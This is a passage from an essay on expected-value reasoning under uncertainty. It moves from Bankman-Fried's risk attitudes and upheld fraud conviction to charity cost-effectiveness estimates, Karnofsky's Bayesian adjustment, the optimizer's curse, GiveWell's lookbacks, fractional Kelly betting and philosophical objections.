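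By Silver's account, Bankman-Fried knew that he might be ruined and thought that anyone unwilling to risk it was doing something wrong. This contradicts part of a review of Silver's book in Actuarial Review by Jim Lynch, a retired chief actuary, who writes that bettors like Bankman-Fried talk constantly about expected value and ignore the probability of ruin. Lynch's distinction between risk-takers and risk managers holds up better. A high average payout doesn't excuse an insurer from staying solvent, and the same is true of an exchange that holds its customers' deposits.

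### The fraud conviction

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him in 2024. The federal appeals court in Manhattan found that he had spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments while assuring them that it was safe.

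On 12 June 2026, that court upheld the conviction, the sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon the same week. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the government's response was due on 16 November. In late October the Supreme Court had not set a date for deciding whether to hear the case. Bankman-Fried maintains that he is innocent and that FTX suffered a run on the bank.

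He argued on appeal that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. Many creditors have since recovered their money. By mid-2026 the bankruptcy estate listed total payments of 105% on customers' approved claims, although it valued their cryptocurrency at November 2022 prices, so they missed the later rise. The appeals judges held that none of this was a defence. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports their view that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money".

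The customers also had the worst of it, however good his investments were. If he staked a customer's $100 on the 60% coin, he kept the profit when the bet won, and the customer lost the deposit when it didn't. The customer lost $40 on average. Bankman-Fried had described a similar imbalance to Cowen in 2022. He pointed out that buyers of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, bear the losses if the issuer fails but get none of the profits if the issuer does well.

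### Whether expected-value reasoning led to the fraud

At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quoted the remark alongside his exchange with Bankman-Fried about the two Earths. The judge evidently saw a connection between the thought experiment and the crime, but the jury could convict without finding one.

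The strongest evidence for a connection comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty. She testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarianism, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he told Cowen and Silver about risk.

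Wiblin had thought such talk was the sort of thing people say in philosophy seminars. Looking back, he still wanted to keep expected value as a theory, but suggested that people check their calculations against common sense and other people's opinions. He also suggested that Bankman-Fried may have had the wrong values, since anyone with decent values would have put a massive penalty on stealing. Silver wondered whether Bankman-Fried had an urge to destroy himself.

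Bankman-Fried's views on bet size can't explain the crime by themselves. Many gamblers bet far more than the Kelly criterion allows and lose only their own money, and secretly moving even 2% of customers' deposits to Alameda would still have been fraud. If Ellison's account is right, the more dangerous belief was that no rule about other people's property should override his own calculation. A person who was very cautious about risk could hold that belief too, and might then commit a smaller fraud that was less likely to be discovered.

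## Charity estimates and the edge that may not exist

A blackjack player calculates an edge from known facts, such as that 16 of the 52 cards in a deck are worth ten. A donor has no comparable facts and relies on a model to estimate how much good a charity does, so one charity's apparent edge over another may be a mistake in the model.

Much of poker is closer to the donor's position than to the card counter's. The essay *The Limits of Poker Theory* argues that serious players mostly reason by telling stories. For example, a player might decide to bluff because an opponent has a weak hand and has just lost two big pots. The opposite story, that a losing opponent will call anything, sounds just as convincing. But a poker player who keeps believing the wrong stories eventually runs out of money.

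GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) shows what goes into a charity estimate. For a bed net campaign in Uganda, GiveWell multiplies the number of young children reached by the years the nets last, the rate at which malaria kills children and the share of those deaths that nets prevent. It adds other benefits, such as higher incomes later in life, and subtracts a third because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway. GiveWell estimates that the nets do 18 times as much good as giving out the same money in cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if five inputs are each 10% too high, the result is 61% too high.

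### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

The best-known argument against trusting such numbers is GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He was criticising donors who admit that an estimate is rough but use it unadjusted because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. One of his examples came from Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group. It had argued that a deworming charity was worth recommending even if the 26% of its budget not spent on treatment programmes was wasted, because that would raise the cost of a year of healthy life only from $3.40 to $4.60. Karnofsky objected that nobody had asked how reliable the $3.40 was. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* later reported "major problems" in one of the most prominent sources of such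 figures.

Karnofsky explained the remedy with restaurant and beer reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate builds this caution into its rankings by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66. Under that formula, a beer with three perfect reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

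Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. The calculation starts from a "prior", which is what the donor would expect of a charity before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the case where both the prior and the error follow a bell curve:

adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

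Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The formula is a weighted average of m and x that gives less weight to the less certain of the two.

Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a model rates one of them at 10. If the model's error has a standard deviation of 3, the adjusted value is (1 + 10/9)/(1 + 1/9), or 1.9. If the error's standard deviation is 1, the adjusted value is (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5. A charity rated at 3 with an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 2.6, which is higher than that of the charity rated at 10 with an error of 3. This is why Karnofsky preferred strong evidence that a charity does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more.

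A donor should be suspicious of the 5.5. If the prior and the error were that narrow, an estimate of 10 would be more than six standard deviations from what the donor should have expected. It is much more likely that either the prior or the assumed error is wrong.

Karnofsky also applied the formula to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. A donor who takes estimates at face value has to pay, since even a tiny chance of preventing so much harm seems worth $10. Karnofsky set the prior mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, and assumed that a claim of size X has an error of size X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), so exaggerating the threat makes it less persuasive, with a claim of 10 adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

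### The replies to Karnofsky

*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, praised the result as support for treating a guess about a futuristic technology differently from a well-established asteroid risk, even when both are assigned the same probability.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting, and said his group already did this informally. He thought Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. On this view, the essay keeps the gambler's rule and only corrects the estimate used in it. Amodei read the essay more broadly. He wrote that expected value may be the right goal, but that people who write down probabilities and multiply them are often misled, because the numbers look decisive and the caveats get lost. Another commenter replied that charities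 may differ by many factors of ten, and that people are bad at noticing such gaps by intuition.

Ord's more technical objection was that bell curves are the wrong shape for cases like the mugging. If a claim ten times as large is less than ten times as unlikely to be true, larger claims still have higher expected value, and the calculation favors giving the mugger the $10. Karnofsky's formula avoids this only because a bell curve makes extreme values almost impossible.

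The prior is also hard to choose. A commenter, David Barry, took a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described the best 5% of charities treating one parasitic disease. A typical one then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of those charities differ by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Karnofsky accepted that he couldn't state his own prior as a number. He preferred to rely openly on judgement, which leaves outsiders with less to check.

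### The best-looking of ten worthless options

Karnofsky's argument applies to a single estimate. Choosing the highest of several adds to the problem, because the highest tends to be too high even if each estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Other researchers published a similar analysis a year later, but hardly anyone noticed, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

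In the simplest version, every option is worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The option with the highest estimate is the one with the luckiest error. According to the pages of the paper reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), that option looks better than it is by an average of 0.56 units when there are two options, 0.85 when there are three, and 1.54 when there are ten. A donor who compares ten useless charities this way will, on average, see an edge of about 1.5 units in the best-looking one.

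The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. So the chosen option's estimate is too high by at least as much as the best option's estimate is. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction to the original paper, they reran a simulation of three options whose true values are one unit apart. The average disappointment was 0.54 units, more than double the original figure of 0.22, although the decision-maker picked the best option 73% of the time. Errors shared by all the estimates also do less damage, since they raise or lower every estimate together.

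Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommended pulling each estimate towards a prior before comparing them. If all the errors are equally large and the options share a prior, this lowers expectations without changing the ranking. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the ranking can also change, because the noisy ones are more likely to land at the top by luck. Ben-Haim accepts that this adjustment works but asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from.

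Technology companies have an easier time with that question. They run many randomised experiments on their products and launch the versions that score best, so they also overestimate their winners. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses data to set the prior and adjusts each result by a different amount. Meta tested the method on its own experiments. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether a company only wants to pick the best version or also wants to know how much good that version will do.

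### How GiveWell treats its estimates

Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) argued that effective altruists should find the curse extremely concerning, because they have compared many causes and are often very uncertain about the ones they chose. Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, proposed that GiveWell simulate the full range of possible results for each programme and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile.

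GiveWell declined to rank programmes by a low percentile because it already reduces doubtful inputs before they enter the model. One study in Kenya found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. It keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements and uses the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine with little adjustment. Using a low percentile as well would penalise deworming twice for the same doubt.

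This works in principle. If every input is a sceptic's best guess, picking the highest total shouldn't lead to disappointment on average. But the cuts have to be the right size, and GiveWell says it can't check most of them. It also found places where it had made no cuts. Its models reduced the benefit of bed nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to allow for mosquitoes that resist insecticide, a difference that came from very noisy tests. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for adjusting the final estimates explicitly. One reader of the EA Forum's copy of GiveWell's page thought the worry was overdone, because if the best programmes are far better than the rest and the errors are fairly small, a bad programme is very unlikely to reach the top by luck.

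GiveWell (2026) still calls its estimates "extremely rough" and says nobody should take them literally, but they remain the most important input into its grants. Since May 2026 it has required a programme to look at least six times as good as its benchmark, giving cash to very poor people. Coefficient Giving, another large funder, estimated in 2022 that its own models rated the same grants 18% higher than GiveWell's did.

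GiveWell has also begun to compare old estimates with what happened. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two programmes in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected a grant for vitamin A supplements to prevent 2,200 deaths and now puts the figure at 450 for the part of the grant spent in the first two years. Its estimate for a grant to New Incentives, which pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated, rose from 4,300 to 7,900 deaths prevented. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell staff reported that about a third as many people as expected had used a programme's chlorine dispensers to treat their water. Bed nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo and a pneumonia programme in Tanzania had done about as well as predicted. According to GiveWell's *May 2026 updates* (2026), a flour fortification programme had done far better than predicted.

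Two of these six grants did much better than expected, two did much worse, and two did about as well as expected. A strong optimizer's curse should produce mostly disappointments, so the record fits GiveWell's claim that its cuts do some good. But six grants that GiveWell chose to review are weak evidence. Most of the reviews also reran a similar model with corrected costs or numbers of people reached. The Congo review went further by comparing the survival of children born just before and just after the nets arrived.

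### When somebody else offers the bet

The optimizer's curse can arise from bad luck alone, even when everyone is honest. Adverse selection is a different danger, in which the other side offers the bet because it knows something the bettor doesn't.

Suppose a gambler judges that he has a 55% chance of winning an even-money bet, an edge of 10%. Some of the people who might offer him the bet already know the result, and they offer it only when he is going to lose. If half of his potential opponents know the result, he will win about 38% of the bets he is offered. His edge disappears once about 18% of potential opponents know. His estimate can be accurate and still be the wrong number to use, because it doesn't account for someone wanting to bet against him.

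Donors face a version of this. Karnofsky pointed out that if donors gave to whichever charity had the highest estimate, charities would have good reason to advertise an impressive programme and keep quiet about how well they ran it. If a charity cites a high estimate when asking for money but won't show its records, the donor has a reason to lower that estimate.

A bettor can allow for what others know by moving an estimate towards their odds. Morse shows in a set of research notes that this is equivalent to betting a fraction of the Kelly stake. Suppose the bettor thinks a team has a 60% chance of winning, the bookmaker's odds imply 50%, and the bettor trusts both estimates equally. The compromise is 55%, which reduces the Kelly stake at even money from 20% of the bankroll to 10%.

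### Staking too much on a real edge

Overestimating an edge can be ruinous even when the edge exists. A bettor who believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time will stake 20% of the bankroll by the Kelly formula. If the true figure is 52%, he still has the best of it on every flip, but his typical growth per flip is

1.2^0.52 × 0.8^0.48 = 0.988

so he loses about 1.2% a flip. After 100 flips with exactly 52 heads, $100 has become $29. The correct stake of 4% would have turned it into $108.

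Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, studied bettors who have to estimate their chances from limited data. They showed that such bettors do better by staking less than the Kelly formula recommends, since the formula treats the estimate as the true probability. They found an improvement in both simulations and tennis betting data. Part of the reason is that overestimating the chance of winning reduces growth more than underestimating it by the same amount. On a 60% coin, a bettor who thinks the chance is 50% doesn't bet and gives up growth of 2.0% a flip. One who thinks it is 70% stakes 40% and ends up 2.2% a flip worse off than with the right stake. The difference between these losses grows with larger errors.

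A commenter on *Never go full Kelly*, a LessWrong post about this work, objected that a consistent Bayesian has no need to stake less. Someone who thinks the coin's true chance is equally likely to be 52%, 60% or 68% should treat the next flip as a 60% chance and stake 20%. That is correct for a single bet if the 60% already reflects everything the bettor knows, including how rare such coins are. Baker and McHale's advice is for people who take the 60% straight from a small sample, as most gamblers do.

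### Doubts that are hard to turn into a probability

Bayesians apply the same reasoning to doubts about a whole model. Suppose a model gives a bet a 60% chance of winning, and the bettor thinks the model is 50% likely to be sound and would estimate 45% without it. The combined chance is 52.5%. At even money that leaves an edge of 5%, and the rule of betting only with an edge still works. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* finds this unsatisfactory because it treats a 50% chance based on shaky reasoning the same as one based on solid reasoning, when people ought to hesitate more over the shaky one.

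Many people do hesitate. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability for the second urn can explain that, since red and black can't both be less likely than 50%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. A bettor can act on it by considering a range of probabilities and judging each bet by the worst of them. If the chance of winning an even-money bet lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, the worst case is an expected loss of 20 cents per dollar, so he declines. He would also decline the other side of the same bet, although one of the two must be at least fair.

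Ben-Haim's alternative uses no probabilities. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option that can withstand the largest error and still reach it. Suppose one charity has an estimate of 10 with a typical error of 3, and another has an estimate of 6 with a typical error of 1. A donor who needs a result of at least 2 should pick the second, because it can fall short of its estimate by four times its typical error and still reach 2, compared with 2.7 times for the first. A donor who needs at least 9 has to pick the first. The method is easy to use, but the choice of charity now depends heavily on the minimum, as it did before on the prior.

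The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a deeper difficulty in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Any act has unforeseeable effects that run on for centuries. Often there is no reason to expect these to be good rather than bad, and she thinks it reasonable to let them cancel out. This is harder to justify when there are real arguments on each side and no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for example, may change the size of a population, with consequences that could plausibly be very good or very bad. If a gift looks good at one end of a donor's honest range of probabilities and harmful at the other, it is indeterminate whether the gift has an edge. A Bayesian will reply that the donor has to act anyway, and that keeping the money is also a bet on the distant future. Both points are true, but neither settles which probability the donor should use.

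Lara Buchak's objection applies even when everybody knows the odds. In *Risk and Rationality*, published in 2013, she argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Her formula for two outcomes is

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². For a $1 bet on the 60% coin, that gives −1 + 0.36 × 2, or minus 28 cents, and such a person turns down a bet with an edge of 20%. A cautious donor who could help ten people for certain would likewise refuse a 1% chance of helping 1,100.

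The usual objection is that refusing good bets one at a time is expensive. Someone who turns down 100 flips of the 60% coin gives up an average of $20 and about a 97% chance of coming out ahead. Under Buchak's theory, a person can avoid this loss by valuing all 100 flips as a package. A donor would then have to decide whether a single grant is one gamble or a small part of everything donors do.

### Paying to find out

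Mike Caro, the poker writer, has a more practical answer. In Poker1's *Making money gambling by taking the worst of it* (2001), he recalls playing miniature golf for money in his twenties against strangers who challenged him. Most of them were better than he was, as adverse selection would predict, and he guesses that he lost to about 20 and beat five. He made money anyway, because he quit after typically losing $20 if he thought he was outclassed, but kept playing and raised the stakes if he thought he was the better player. He found that most amateurs wouldn't quit until their losses hurt.

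Caro calls this taking the worst of it, but the whole plan can have a positive expected value. Suppose he has a one in five chance of being the better player, and the better player always wins. He loses $12 on average in the first $20 game. If being better lets him win another $100 afterwards, that adds $20 on average, so the plan is worth $8. The plan depends on a low-stakes first game, a quick and clear result, and an opponent who will keep playing for more money.

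GiveWell's grants to New Incentives followed a similar course. A staff member remembers that the first grant, of $17 million, was close to GiveWell's minimum standard and that GiveWell nearly didn't make it. The programme then turned out to cost about half as much per child as expected, and GiveWell says its total support has since passed $140 million.

Caro could tell from the scorecard that he had lost, but the chlorine dispensers show how much harder it is for a donor to find out. GiveWell had expected about half of the people at the water points to use them, and the charity's own monitoring showed no problem. A separate study in Kenya, which happened to cover some of the same areas, found much lower use. Further checks suggested that staff hadn't followed the written procedure for choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. GiveWell had to pay for a second set of measurements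 to learn how its bet was doing.
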